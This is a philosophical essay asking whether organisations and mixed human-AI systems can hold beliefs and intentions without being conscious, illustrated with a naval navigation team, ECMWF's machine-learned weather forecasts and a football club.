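# Whether systems of humans and AI can have beliefs and intentions without a conscious subject

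## What it means to have an attitude, and to have it now

People ascribe beliefs, wants and intentions to organisations almost as readily as to one another. They say that a company believes demand will fall next year, or that a court wants more evidence. Some philosophers take this literally and call the organisation a group agent, meaning an organised group that forms its own attitudes and acts on them. Others treat it as a figure of speech, or as shorthand for what the people inside think. AI has added new candidates for group agency. An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by choosing its own steps, and a mixed group is a group agent with both humans and AI agents as members. In a multi-agent deployment, several AI agents run at once and exchange messages or share a workspace, sometimes with no person taking part.

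Suppose a system of humans and AI, taken as a whole, feels nothing. Could it still have a belief or an intention of its own? And could that attitude be active at a given moment, as a person's judgement is when she sees clouds and concludes that it will rain? Much of the disagreement depends on what an attitude is and what "conscious" means, and philosophers use both words in more than one way.

### Attitudes and their contents

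Ana reads the forecast at breakfast and comes to believe that it will rain this afternoon. Her belief is about the afternoon's weather. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, and they call a state that has it an intentional state. "Intentional" in this sense has no special tie to intending. Ana's belief and her visual experience of the grey sky are both intentional states, even if she intends to do nothing about either.

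Ana believes that it will rain this afternoon. The content of her belief is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses, so an English sentence and its German translation express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. Ana's neighbour, who has a dry garden, wants it to rain this afternoon, so he has a different attitude to the same proposition. If the afternoon stays dry, Ana has made a mistake, while her neighbour has merely not got what he wanted.

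An attitude requires more than a content. The line "demand will fall" in a company's files might be a forecast, a rumour someone noted down, or a printer test. For the company to believe that demand will fall, something about the company has to amount to taking that to be true.

The line in the file also raises the question of where aboutness comes from. A road sign is about the bend ahead only because people use it to warn of bends. Its intentionality is derived, meaning that it comes from the states of the people who put the sign up and read it. Source intentionality is aboutness that a state has in itself, and Ana's thought about the rain is a typical example. One of the main disputes is whether anything in a company or a computer has more than derived intentionality.

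### Standing and occurrent attitudes

By eleven o'clock Ana is in a meeting about something else. She still believes that it will rain, but she isn't thinking about it, so her belief is a standing attitude. At noon she sees her umbrella, thinks "it's going to rain" and picks it up. The belief is now occurrent, or active. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this difference to the one between saying that a woman runs a six-minute mile, which can be true while she sleeps, and saying that she is running one now. On a common picture of memory, a standing belief is a stored representation, and it becomes occurrent when the thinker retrieves it for reasoning or planning.

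The definition of "active" matters here. Crane cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who knew of no plausible account of "occurrent belief" except one that ties it to present awareness. If that were what "occurrent" meant, a company or computer that feels nothing could not have an occurrent attitude, whatever else was true of it. Bartlett (2018), in *Occurrent states*, rejects two accounts that he says philosophers commonly take for granted, that occurrent states are conscious states and that they are manifestations of dispositions. He proposes that they are active states. This leaves open whether a system that feels nothing can have occurrent attitudes, because one can look for activity, such as a state's present effects on other states and on behaviour, and ask separately whether anyone feels anything.

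Crane raises a more radical worry in *Unconscious Belief and Conscious Thought*, where he concludes that no belief is ever occurrent. He starts from the idea that to believe something is to take it to be the case. Beliefs can guide action only if they outlast the moment in which the believer acquires them, since a creature without lasting beliefs would have to learn every fact about its surroundings afresh. Persistence is therefore essential to belief, and we ordinarily say that Ana still believes the forecast after she dozes off. An occurrence, however, exists only while it is going on. When Ana's attention moves elsewhere, her episode of thinking about rain ends but her belief continues, so the episode cannot be the belief. He holds that what people call an occurrent belief is an episode of being conscious of what one believes.

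Crane thinks that whether to call the conscious episode a "belief" too is more than a quarrel about a word. The episode goes out of existence when we fall asleep and the belief does not, so a shared name would hide a basic difference. He adds that nobody speaks of "occurrent knowledge", although knowledge plays much the same role as belief. Pitt, in *Conscious Belief*, rejects the premise that belief persists through sleep, and argues that talk of what sleepers believe is not literally true. He compares saying that an unconscious woman believes something to saying that she sings well. It means roughly that when she consciously considers the content, she consciously affirms it, and for Pitt that conscious affirmation is the real belief.

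It isn't necessary to decide between them, because they agree that there are episodes of judging. Crane sorts these into three kinds:

- Ana may weigh the evidence and make up her mind, in which case the judgement is the forming of a belief. He compares this with deciding, which is the forming of an intention.
- Something she already believes may come to mind without effort, as when a colleague asks about the weather.
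- She may deliberate about what she already believes, to work out what it is or what follows from it.

Judging, deliberating and acting on an intention are the clearest test cases for a group or a machine because each happens at a particular time, even if the intention being acted on has been dormant for months. If a company or a set of AI agents does any of these things, there should be an identifiable process with a beginning and an end. A company's standing belief, by contrast, might be no more than a line in a planning document and the readiness of staff to follow it, and a critic can fairly ask whether this is anything beyond storage.

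An event, such as an episode of judging, may be a poor guide to the standing attitude. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, describe a harmony, when things go well, between beliefs that govern action and the conscious episodes in which people express them. But Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, considers a person who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal, yet often acts as if they were not. He thinks this person's occurrent judgement diverges from their dispositional belief. Similarly, if a board resolves one thing while the firm goes on doing another, it would be a mistake to infer the firm's standing attitude from the minutes alone.

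### Two meanings of "conscious"

The philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "consciousness". As Crane reports his definitions, a state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Pain is the standard example. A representation is access conscious if it is "poised", in Block's word, to enter freely into reasoning and to guide directly what the subject does and says. Ana's thought about rain is conscious in both senses. At least in theory, one seems possible without the other. For example, a company's sales forecast may reach every department, shape its plans and appear in its public statements without there being anything it is like to be the company.

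Crane doubts that access is a kind of consciousness in its own right. He argues that a poised representation is only ready to be used, like money that one could withdraw but never does, whereas consciousness is something that happens. Block later spoke of "broadcasting" a representation instead, but he explained this as making the representation available to other systems, and Crane asks what happens if those systems never use it. Crane also points out that everyone agrees much of the brain's information-processing is unconscious. He thinks that accessing a mental state means bringing its content into phenomenal consciousness, so access presupposes experience. Block allowed that access consciousness might be "parasitic" on phenomenal consciousness.

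If Crane is right, the widely circulated sales forecast does not give the company any kind of consciousness. But the forecast is still circulated and used, whatever we call that. Theories of attitudes differ on whether this is enough for the company to have an attitude.

### Three theories of what makes a state an attitude

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the comparison of a hard drive, which can be plastic or steel so long as it takes in and returns data in the right way. The roles usually given to belief include arising from perception and inference, combining with a desire to produce an intention, and leading to sincere assertion. This list does not include feeling, so functionalism predicts that a system that feels nothing can have beliefs if its states play these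 roles. But the prediction depends on which roles are listed. Declan Smithies, whose view the encyclopedia places with the dispositional accounts of belief, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to feel conviction about it, and an unfeeling system would fail that test. Bartlett (2017) also argues, in *Functionalism and the Problem of Occurrent States*, that a functional state, as philosophers usually conceive it, cannot be a process, while occurrent states are processes. His argument concerns conscious experience, but the same premise would apply to judging. A functionalist who wants to say that a company is judging something now may therefore have to describe the company's internal processes as well as an abstract causal role.

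Interpretivists hold that a system has attitudes if ascribing them is the best way to explain and predict what it does. Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict behaviour: from physical law, from what a thing's parts are for, and from the beliefs and desires a rational agent in its position would have, which he called the intentional stance. On his view, having beliefs is just behaving in patterns that the intentional stance captures and the other methods miss, and he accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have them. So on interpretivism, as on functionalism, an unfeeling system can have attitudes. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, notes the common complaint that this makes agency depend on the observer, and he prefers to ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view the system as an agent. Dennett also allowed that incompatible interpretations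 can fit equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. This is a problem for groups, because an interpretation that ascribes an attitude to a firm might fit as well as one that ascribes attitudes only to its managers. And because the patterns extend over time, interpretivism seems better suited to determining what a system believes in general than whether it is judging something at a particular moment.

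Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, gives a related reason for leaving consciousness aside. He calls belief and desire "shallow" concepts, meaning that whether they apply to a system depends little on how it works inside. He observes that psychologists routinely discuss unconscious biases and explain insect behaviour without assuming that insects feel. He concedes that this will not satisfy anyone who thinks mental states cannot genuinely be about anything without consciousness.

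Phenomenal intentionality theory is the view that would leave them unsatisfied. Its proponents hold that all aboutness is, or derives from, the aboutness of conscious experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) separates three strengths of the claim. On the strong version every intentional state is a conscious state, so a system that feels nothing has no attitudes. Few philosophers go this far, partly because standing beliefs such as Ana's during her meeting then become hard to explain. On the weak version some intentional states are conscious ones, and nothing follows about the rest. Most proponents accept the moderate version: intentional states that are not conscious get their aboutness at least partly from states that are. This predicts that an unfeeling system has no source intentionality, but it leaves room for derived attitudes if the system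 stands in the right relation to somebody's experience. (All three claims concern actual intentional states. A proponent could grant that some merely possible being thinks without feeling, but that concession would not help an existing company.)

### Two ways to lack a conscious subject

Which relation is the right one matters because "without a conscious subject" can mean either that the system as a whole is not conscious or that nothing in it is. A company normally has employees who feel and think, even if the company as a whole does not. A set of AI agents working alone may contain no consciousness at all, though Shevlin says experts remain deeply divided over whether AI systems could have experiences.

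Moderate phenomenal intentionality theorists have three accounts of how aboutness passes from conscious states to others, with different implications for the two readings. John Searle takes a standing belief to be a disposition to have a conscious thought with the same or related content. A company's forecast can dispose its employees to have such thoughts, but the thoughts are then the employees', which makes it less clear that the belief is the company's. AI agents that feel nothing cannot be disposed to have conscious thoughts. Terence Horgan and John Tienson appeal instead to functional links with conscious states. A company has many such links within it, whereas unfeeling agents could have them only with people outside the system, such as their designers and users. Uriah Kriegel grounds aboutness in how a possible ideal interpreter would read the system. The conscious mind in his account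 is the interpreter's, so it does not obviously matter whether the system has any conscious parts.

Having conscious members makes it easier to explain where a group's attitudes get their aboutness, but harder to show that the attitudes are the group's own. A sceptic about companies can say that every real attitude belongs to some employee, and that "the company believes" merely summarises those attitudes. With a group of unfeeling AI agents, there are no conscious members to attribute the attitudes to. The sceptic has to say either that the individual agents have attitudes without consciousness, which concedes much of what is in dispute, or that there are no attitudes there at all.

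Two popular arguments do not establish that a system can have attitudes without a conscious subject. Dennett wrote that a person is an assemblage of mindless cells, and List uses the remark to argue that mechanical parts do not by themselves rule out agency in an AI system. That seems right, but a person made of mindless cells is conscious, so the example cannot show that a whole without consciousness could also be an agent. The other argument starts from unconscious human thought. Peter Carruthers, interviewed by Scientific American, says that judgements, decisions and intentions never become conscious, and that we know of them only by interpreting things like inner speech and imagery. Shepherd, in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, argues that Carruthers has not established this for decisions. Even if he had, these judgements and decisions would still occur in people who are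 conscious of a great deal else, so they would not show that an attitude can be active in a system with no conscious subject.

### Five questions for every case

People often use similar words to attribute beliefs and intentions to groups and machines, even when the facts behind those attributions are very different. Asking the same five questions about each attribution shows the differences, and we can illustrate this with the company that "believes" demand will fall.

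1. **What content does the speaker ascribe?** "Demand will fall" is a proposition that could turn out false. "The company is nervous" may ascribe a mood, or nothing definite.
2. **What carries it?** The carrier could be a document, a database entry, the memories of several managers, or a pattern in how all of these interact. If nothing carries the content, only an interpretivist has much left to work with.
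3. **Is it active now?** A forecast in a drawer is at most a standing attitude. Something more is going on while the planning committee uses it to cut an order.
4. **Does it differ from the members' attitudes?** If every manager expects demand to fall, the company's belief may just be theirs. If most of them privately expect a rise and the company's procedures still commit it to planning for a fall, there is a stronger case that the attitude belongs to the company.
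5. **Which conscious subjects are present?** Here the answer should cover the members, the whole, and anyone outside who designs the system or reads its output, since a person in any of these places could be the source of whatever aboutness it has.

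## A ship's navigation team fixes its position

When a large naval ship enters harbour, a team of up to ten people works out its position about every three minutes. They do most of this aloud or on paper, so an observer can watch a piece of information pass from one person to the next. Edwin Hutchins, then a civilian scientist for the US Navy, recorded such teams in the 1980s. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he treats the whole team as "a cognitive and computational system". This approach is called distributed cognition, the study of thinking as a process spread over several people and their tools.

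### One fix, step by step

Charles Bazerman (1996), in a *Review Symposium* on the book, describes how the team fixes its position on the ship that Hutchins calls the *Palau*. A bearing taker stands on each side of the ship with a telescopic sight. On a signal over the intercom, the two sight three landmarks that the team has already chosen, and read each one's bearing (its compass direction from the ship) off a scale.

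Suppose a member of the team measures the bearing of a water tower as 237 degrees. He has to know which tower the team means and how to read the scale, but he doesn't have to think about where the ship is, or even think of 237 as a direction. In *Learning from Error*, which draws on observations aboard several ships, Seifert and Hutchins remark that for him the bearing may be no more than "a string of three digits".

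He reports "237" over the intercom. The recorder, on the bridge, writes it in the log and repeats it aloud for the plotter. The recorder now has all three numbers but not the ship's position. Meanwhile, another member of the team measures the depth of the water.

The plotter turns the digits back into a direction by setting them on a hoey, a protractor with a movable arm. *Hoey Position Plotter* explains that the user can set the arm without mental calculation. The plotter then draws a line on the chart through the water tower. The ship must be somewhere on that line, because only from there would the tower bear 237. A second line crosses the first and gives a position, and a third checks it. The three lines usually form a small triangle, and a bad bearing makes it larger.

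The plotter projects the next position from this fix, using the ship's course and speed. At ten knots, for example, the ship will move half a nautical mile in three minutes. The navigator and an assistant supervise the work, interpret the chart and the log, and compare the fix with other readings, such as radar. The result goes to the conning officer, who is responsible for the ship's movements.

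Hutchins describes this as the propagation of a representational state across different media. The content "the tower bears 237" passes from a scale to a voice, a log and a pencil line, and stays the same throughout. "The ship is here" first appears when the plotter combines the lines. According to Bazerman, some senior members understand everyone's job, but nobody is aware of everything going on at any one moment.

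### Whose judgement is it?

Suppose an officer says that the team "thinks we're half a mile off the breakwater". The attributed belief has definite content, which the mark on the chart represents. It is harder to say when that content is active, and in whom.

Until the bearing lines cross on the chart, the team has only a prediction of the ship's position from the previous round. The position is then marked in pencil, but the mark has no effect until someone looks at it. Crane's objection to representations that are merely ready for use applies here. The content "the ship is here" becomes active when the plotter or the navigator reads the chart and uses what he sees. By then it is part of that person's conscious thought, though the bearing takers may never think it.

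Fixing the position is clearly something the team does, since it would be false to say that the navigator did it alone. It has a beginning and an end, so it is an occurrent process that belongs to the team. It doesn't follow that the judgement at the end also belongs to the team, because a process carried out by several people can end in a judgement that only one of them makes.

Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, insists on this distinction. He argues that distributed cognition is not by definition group-level cognition, because group-level cognition would require the group to go through changes in cognitive states that have source intentionality. The entries in the log don't have source intentionality. "237" is about a direction because sailors use it that way, and some of the people its aboutness depends on are ashore. Bruno Latour, another reviewer in the same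 symposium, points out that engineers and cartographers put up some of the landmarks with the map in mind. The marks could therefore get their aboutness from many conscious subjects, which suits the moderate phenomenal intentionality theorist. This explains how the chart can be about the harbour, but it doesn't make the team the one who judges.

One can therefore accept everything Hutchins observed and still doubt that the team has attitudes. Button (1997), reviewing *Cognition in the Wild*, described it as two books, an ethnography of navigation and a set of exhortations to cognitive science, "uneasily moored alongside one another". Latour, by contrast, drops the individual mind altogether. He thinks it is meaningless to ask what is in the plotter's mind, and that one can only observe how he coordinates the chart, the reports and his orders. This would not much help someone who wants to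 say that the team believes something, since it removes the ordinary notion of a believer for people as well as for groups. Hutchins is more cautious. He makes no special commitment about what computations go on inside people, and says that people cannot be described entirely in computational terms.

### Minds made of specialised parts

If the team has a judgement of its own, something about its organisation must make that so. In a review, Tollefsen calls Bryce Huebner's *Macrocognition* (2014) the most sustained and detailed defence of group minds available. Huebner starts from the intentional stance, but he thinks that successful prediction is not enough and that we also need to know what structure inside the system makes the predictions come true.

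His answer starts from the individual human mind, which he takes to be a network of specialised subsystems. Each handles a narrow range of information that doesn't include the overall task. These subsystems consist of simpler parts, down to components as simple as an on/off switch. If this is how a person comes to have a mind, a group organised in the same way could have one too. This account does not require the group to feel anything.

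Huebner sets three conditions. The group must contain a variety of subroutines, each dedicated to a particular computational task. The people and tools that carry out these subroutines must combine their results through local interfaces. Each interface must use what he calls a "trading language", which lets the parts build complex representations with little information about how the other parts work.

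The navigation team seems to be a good fit. Three-digit bearings work well as a trading language because the plotter can use "237" without knowing how the tower looked through the sight. The team also represents where the ship will be in three minutes, whereas Huebner finds that a honeybee colony, which he counts as a minimal mind, has representations tied to its immediate surroundings.

But Huebner also says when we should *not* posit a group mind, and two of his three exclusions cause trouble for the team:

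- The first covers organisations that exist to achieve the goals of a few powerful people. Their representations are for those people and not for the group. A navigation team works for the conning officer.
- The second covers complex behaviour that arises from simple rules followed by individuals, as when termites build a nest. A trained team with a shared chart is not much like this.
- The third covers groups whose members already have the same kind of capacity, where the group's computations are no more sophisticated than theirs. Seifert and Hutchins report that one person does the navigating most of the time. The team takes over in confined waters, where the work can become too much for anyone alone. It seems to be doing the same calculation under more pressure.

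So the team is a doubtful case by Huebner's own standards, although it fits his picture of specialised parts well. He warns that groups will seldom meet the three conditions. He tentatively suggests crime scene investigation teams and the large collaborations of high-energy physics as examples of richer group minds, but has serious reservations even about these. Tollefsen is more hopeful. She suspects that a close look at how people make sense of a group, for instance in a legal investigation, would show that the intentional stance fails where the group has no unified perspective. A navigation team would do quite well on that test, at least about the ship's position, because everyone works towards the same chart.

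### What would a team's belief explain?

Robert Rupert thinks that a group state has to earn its place by explaining something. Rupert, in *Against Group Cognitive States*, sets consciousness aside on purpose. He believes that groups so clearly lack experience that an argument from consciousness might be over too quickly to teach us anything. He asks instead about cognitive states, meaning roughly states that make a distinctive contribution to causing intelligent behaviour. (He has a separate objection to the idea that one person's mind extends into her tools.)

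Rupert's example is Microsoft hiring someone called Sally. The members of the hiring committee vote, someone in human resources sends a letter, and money reaches her account. The thoughts and actions of these people, together with the physical things they pass around, seem to explain everything that happened, so an intention belonging to Microsoft would add nothing to the explanation. Rupert tentatively concludes that groups don't have cognitive states, but accepts that new evidence could change this.

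The bearing taker sees the tower, the recorder hears a number, and the plotter draws a line and forms a belief about where the ship is. The navigator reads the chart and advises a turn. If we add that the team believes the ship is here, we don't seem to learn anything more about why the ship turned.

An obvious objection is that this reasoning would also eliminate people's beliefs. Neuroscience could in principle explain all of the navigator's movements by what his neurons do, yet nobody concludes that he has no beliefs. Rupert replies that each of us has first-person evidence of our own mental states, although he gives this little weight because introspection is unreliable. His more important reply is that replacing the team's belief with the navigator's stays within psychology and just uses fewer beliefs, whereas replacing beliefs with neurons means giving up psychology, along with patterns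 in behaviour that no other science captures well.

The second answer seems right to me as a rule of method, but it only works if the replacement loses nothing. Rupert's best illustration is foraging. If 80% of the food is at one site and 20% at another, a population of animals will often divide itself in roughly those proportions, as though it had solved a problem. But an individual great tit already divides its visits in the same way, so the pattern in a group of a hundred is just the sum of what each bird does.

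A position fix isn't a sum of this kind, because it depends not just on what the bearing takers believe but also on the chart, the three-line procedure and who speaks to whom. Hutchins simulated communities of connected neural networks and found that more communication was not always better, which suggests that the pattern of connections matters as well as the abilities of the members. Rupert can accept this, because he can mention the connections too, and the way a team is organised can explain a great deal without being a belief. His opponent needs a case that we can't explain without mentioning what the *team* took to be true.

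### A misread bearing

Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error in the navigation teams they observed, but the teams detected and corrected virtually all of the errors themselves. Some ships even assign an evaluator, who takes no part in the calculations and watches for mistakes. This reliability belongs to the team, because its members would leave many more mistakes uncorrected if they worked alone.

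Suppose the tower is two miles away and the bearing taker reads its bearing as 273 instead of 237. The recorder copies the number correctly. The plotter's line passes more than a mile from the ship, and the triangle on his chart is huge. He hasn't seen the tower and can't tell from the triangle alone which bearing is wrong, so he compares the lines with the projected position and asks for the tower's bearing again. The bearing taker, who hasn't seen the triangle, reports 237 this time.

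Rupert can explain the correction without saying, as we naturally would, that the team noticed its mistake. The plotter saw a large triangle, knew that good bearings make a small one, and asked someone to look again. People had devised the procedure that made the error visible and taught it to him.

The evidence on how teams learn strengthens Rupert's position. Sailors start with the simplest jobs, such as taking bearings, and move on to jobs that use the results. A person who finds an error has therefore usually done the job in which it arose, and can often guess what went wrong. In one exchange that Seifert and Hutchins recorded, a novice had to work out how far west the ship could continue from noon and still be back in harbour by 1600. He measured four hours' travel out from the harbour, forgetting that the ship needed time to return. A more experienced quartermaster saw what the novice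 was doing and objected. One person's understanding of another explains the correction. This overlap in knowledge also makes the team less like Huebner's network, whose parts have little information about each other's workings.

A case in which nobody understood the solution is harder for Rupert. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins 1991) describes a ship that lost the use of an important piece of navigational equipment while entering harbour. After a rather chaotic search for a new way to divide the work, the team settled into one. Hutchins argues that the common-sense assumption that someone must have consciously thought out the new arrangement may be quite misleading.

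The fact that the members lack an attitude is not evidence that the group has it. If no member had the plan, there may have been no plan. Each person could have adjusted to the people next to him until the work ran smoothly, which would make the case close to the termites' nest that Huebner excludes. A better candidate for a group belief would be a ship that steered by a position no one aboard believed, but the routine of checking exists to prevent that.

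### When an instrument interprets

Rupert's explanation uses the members' cognitive states and the noncognitive things they handle. The log and the hoey are clearly noncognitive. It is harder to classify a program that combines satellite, radar and depth readings, rejects one as faulty and recommends a turn. If the navigator follows the recommendation, the explanation of the turn includes a step that resembles a judgement and that no human took.

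Rupert could treat the program as one more physical structure, although a complicated one. Or he could accept that it has cognitive states and add these to the crew's. The team's own belief would be redundant in either case, but he could no longer assume that people do all of the thinking. He also notes that a group normally acts only through its members, but allows that an automated factory might be an exception. A ship whose navigation program controls the rudder might be another.

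Using an instrument to interpret data also changes how a crew discovers errors. A plotter knows how people misread bearings because he used to take them, but nobody on the bridge has learned how the software goes wrong by doing its job. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket after the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver had switched to dead reckoning, which projects a position from course and speed, and the autopilot kept steering by the projected positions. The officers mistook them for satellite fixes. *On Your Watch: Automation on the Bridge* retraces the events from the crew's point of view because outsiders find it hard to see why the officers didn't cross-check.

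The false position was certainly active that day, because the autopilot was steering by it. But the officers believed it too, so there is no need to attribute a further belief to the crew and equipment together. If the officers had rejected the position while the autopilot kept using it, the ship would have followed a position that no person aboard accepted. Even then, the false position would most obviously belong to the navigation equipment, and it would be strange to say that the team believed it.

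## A weather agency and a football club: belief without a conscious believer

Ana believes it will rain because she read a weather agency's forecast. Most of us would say that the agency believes it will rain too, and the philosopher Umut Baysan (2022), a functionalist about attitudes, argues that this could be literally true. Information that rain is likely causes Ana's belief, which leads her to tell other people to expect rain. A weather agency can also receive such information and report that it will rain. Something in Ana's brain plays this causal role for her, and something about the agency's structure plays it for the agency.

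The role as described is very easy to fill. A moisture sensor that sends a text when the air gets damp also takes in information and issues reports, but it would be odd to say that it believes anything. Baysan says only that the role *includes* these two things, so he can add more. A real forecasting centre does much more than the sensor, and machine-learned models now do part of that work.

### Where one forecast comes from

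The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces global forecasts that national weather agencies use. Suppose Ana's national agency uses these forecasts and announces on Monday that there is a 70% chance of rain in her town on Thursday afternoon.

A forecast begins with measurements from satellites, weather stations, ships and aircraft. According to *From space to forecast* (2026), ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and, after quality control, makes about 60 million available to its physics-based forecasting system. Satellites detect radiation, which scientists have to interpret to estimate temperature. The system then combines the observations with a short-range forecast to estimate the state of the atmosphere at that moment, as ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains. Forecasters call this estimate the analysis.

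The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) starts from the analysis. ECMWF has run it operationally since 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). A physics-based model uses physical laws to calculate how the atmosphere will change, whereas AIFS has learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, by Lang and Magnusson, explains that such models build each new prediction on their last one. AIFS predicts the weather six hours ahead, uses that prediction as the starting point for the next six hours, and continues for 15 days. ECMWF describes one version as a collection of 51 slightly different forecasts. If it rains over Ana's town in 36 of the 51, the chance of rain is roughly 70%.

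None of these steps requires anyone to think about Ana's town, but people contribute before and after them. ECMWF's scientists choose the training data and decide when to replace a model. In May 2026 they upgraded the physics-based system and AIFS on the same day because, ECMWF (2026) reports, the old AIFS performed worse when it started from the new system's data. After the models have run, a forecaster at the national agency may adjust the result. Taimar Ala, who heads Estonia's Environment Agency, estimates in ERR News' *Weatherman* that human expertise improves on the models by roughly 10%, sometimes by as much as 18%.

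If anything here believes that it will rain on Thursday, the 70% forecast that the agency issues is a better candidate than the individual model runs. There is rain over Ana's town in 36 runs and a dry afternoon in 15, but each run is only one way the weather could develop, so it would make little sense to credit ECMWF with 36 beliefs that contradict 15 others. The forecast has definite content, and it is active whenever a program or a person uses it to decide something. It may also differ from what the staff think. The forecaster on duty might privately expect the rain to miss the town, but follow a rule that requires her to publish the models' figure.

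### The Argument from Endorsement

Rupert's case against group cognitive states left consciousness aside, but Overgaard and Salice (2019) make it the central issue in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*. They argue against the view that a group can literally believe things, just as a person can, without any consciousness of its own. Their argument concerns what makes a state a belief. They don't deny that groups have states that carry information, since in some sense even tree rings do, and they don't rely on Searle and Kriegel's claim that genuine aboutness requires consciousness.

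Overgaard, in *Can groups believe that p?*, applies it to a football club. FC Barcelona seems to think that it will win La Liga, the Spanish league, next year. The argument against taking this literally runs as follows:

1. To believe something is to endorse it, which means taking it to be true.
2. Anyone who endorses something is disposed to judge consciously that it is true, at least when she is awake, considers the question, and isn't confused or deceiving herself.
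3. FC Barcelona, as distinct from its players and staff, has no consciousness, so it isn't disposed to judge anything consciously.
4. Therefore FC Barcelona doesn't believe that it will win the league.

Belief involves taking something to be true, almost by definition. The controversial claim is that taking something to be true involves a disposition to judge consciously. The disposition need not show itself, and Ana has it throughout her meeting. Overgaard and Salice use "conscious judgement" to mean a conscious thought that comes with assent, so that the thought seems true to her. Having the sentence run through her head would not be enough.

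Their first defence of this claim is to ask what else endorsement could be. They consider four alternatives and reject them all:

- It might consist in representing something as being so. But someone who assumes a claim in order to refute it does that too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines go on looking unequal to people who know that they are equal. AIFS offers a similar case. ECMWF released a new version in August 2025 to correct a problem with its rain forecasts, and a forecaster who knew of the problem could have seen rain on her screen without expecting any.
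- It might consist in a readiness to draw inferences. But a person who only wants to know what would follow from a claim will draw the same inferences as a person who believes it.
- It might consist in a readiness to act. Here they borrow an example from the philosopher William Alston. A military commander has to position his troops without knowing where the enemy is. He assumes that the enemy has taken a nearby hill and gives the orders that make most sense if so. He may act just like someone who believes that the enemy is there, although he has no settled view.
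- It might be a basic attitude that we can't explain any further. Overgaard and Salice would accept this only as a last resort, since they think that they have an explanation.

Their other defence is that endorsement without the disposition makes little sense. If something would never seem true to a person, even when she is awake and alert, her memory is working well, and she considers it carefully, then surely she doesn't take it to be true. They compare attributing endorsement without the disposition to saying that someone likes the taste of chili because a pleasure centre in her brain responds to it, even though she is not disposed to enjoy it.

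Real people have states of roughly this kind, which the philosopher Stephen Stich called subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. A native speaker of English can hear that "Many times have I told him" is grammatical. Something in her presumably contains information about when English allows the verb to come before its subject, but she can't state the rule if asked. Unlike a grammarian who has worked out the rule, she doesn't believe it, even though the information shapes her speech.

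Overgaard and Salice argue that the disposition to judge that something is true must belong to whoever has the belief. This is their reply to the objection, which a defender of group belief might raise, that FC Barcelona's members are conscious and many of them are disposed to judge that the club will win. If small conscious beings inside Jack could judge that a grammatical rule holds, but Jack himself could not, the belief would be theirs, not his. This seems right, and it applies to the weather agency and its staff too.

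Another objection is that the argument starts from human belief and demands that groups match it. Overgaard and Salice report that Margaret Gilbert and Daniel Pilchman distinguish individual belief from collective belief and see no reason why concepts designed for individuals should fit groups neatly. Overgaard and Salice reply that, whatever conditions suffice for collective belief, some of the speaker's unconscious grammatical information will probably meet them. If that makes the information a belief, people believe rules they have never heard of. If it doesn't, the defender is setting a lower standard for groups than for people and must explain why. Defenders of group minds usually complain about double standards themselves, so they can't easily dismiss this reply.

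### Would access consciousness be enough?

Defenders of group belief can reply that the argument equivocates between Block's two meanings of "conscious". A group that lacks experience may still have access consciousness, meaning that a content is available for it to use. List says that group agents certainly have this, and Tollefsen and Huebner are open to the idea. If a conscious judgement requires only access consciousness, the weather agency can make one.

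Overgaard and Salice doubt that anything could have access consciousness if it had no experience at all. Block describes a patient who considers himself blind but can read words in a small part of his visual field. He has no experience of seeing a word but "just knows" what it is. This may be a case of access without experience, but it involves only one state in a man who has other experiences. Block himself denies that a creature without any experience could be access conscious. The defender can grant this, as she could grant Crane's similar doubt, and still hold that the system has the access.

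Overgaard and Salice's second answer is that no amount of availability for reasoning amounts to bringing a belief's content to mind. Jack, for example, believes that penguins live at the South Pole. While he looks for a beer in the fridge, this belief is available for his reasoning, but he isn't thinking about penguins. He still wouldn't be thinking about them if a further state that represented the belief were also available. Overgaard and Salice conclude that bringing the content to mind requires experience. They admit that they haven't excluded every alternative, and they challenge their opponents to find one.

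A belief might instead stop being merely available when it is used. When a visitor asks Jack where penguins live and he works out an answer, his belief contributes to his reasoning. Bartlett's account of occurrent states as active states allows for this without mentioning experience. Similarly, a forecast on the agency's server is available all day, but it is in use while a program calculates from it whether to issue a flood warning. Overgaard and Salice could object that the program has used the content without consciously accessing it. That is true, but it matters only if belief requires conscious access, which they think it does because of their account of endorsement.

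### Relying on a claim and revising it

Overgaard and Salice consider inference and behaviour separately and reject each. A functionalist could combine them and add a third element. On this proposal, a system takes a claim to be true if it relies on the claim wherever it matters, across quite different tasks, and gives it up when the evidence counts against it.

The commander fails this test. He relies on the claim that the enemy holds the hill when he positions his troops, because that is the safe assumption. But if one of his own patrols may be up there, the safe assumption when he decides whether to shell the hill is that the enemy is *not* there, and he will rely on that instead. If headquarters asks where the enemy is, he will say that he doesn't know. If a scout reports that the hill is probably empty, he may leave the troops where they are, because the cautious plan still makes sense,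 whereas someone who believed that the enemy was there would change her mind. Overgaard and Salice's claim that the commander's dispositions may be indistinguishable from a believer's seems plausible only if we look at a single decision.

The speaker's grammatical information doesn't count as a belief either, because she can use it to speak and to understand others but not to teach a foreigner the rule or to find a mistake in a textbook. The functionalist can therefore hold people and groups to the same standard without saying that people have beliefs about rules they have never heard of, which makes the dilemma much weaker.

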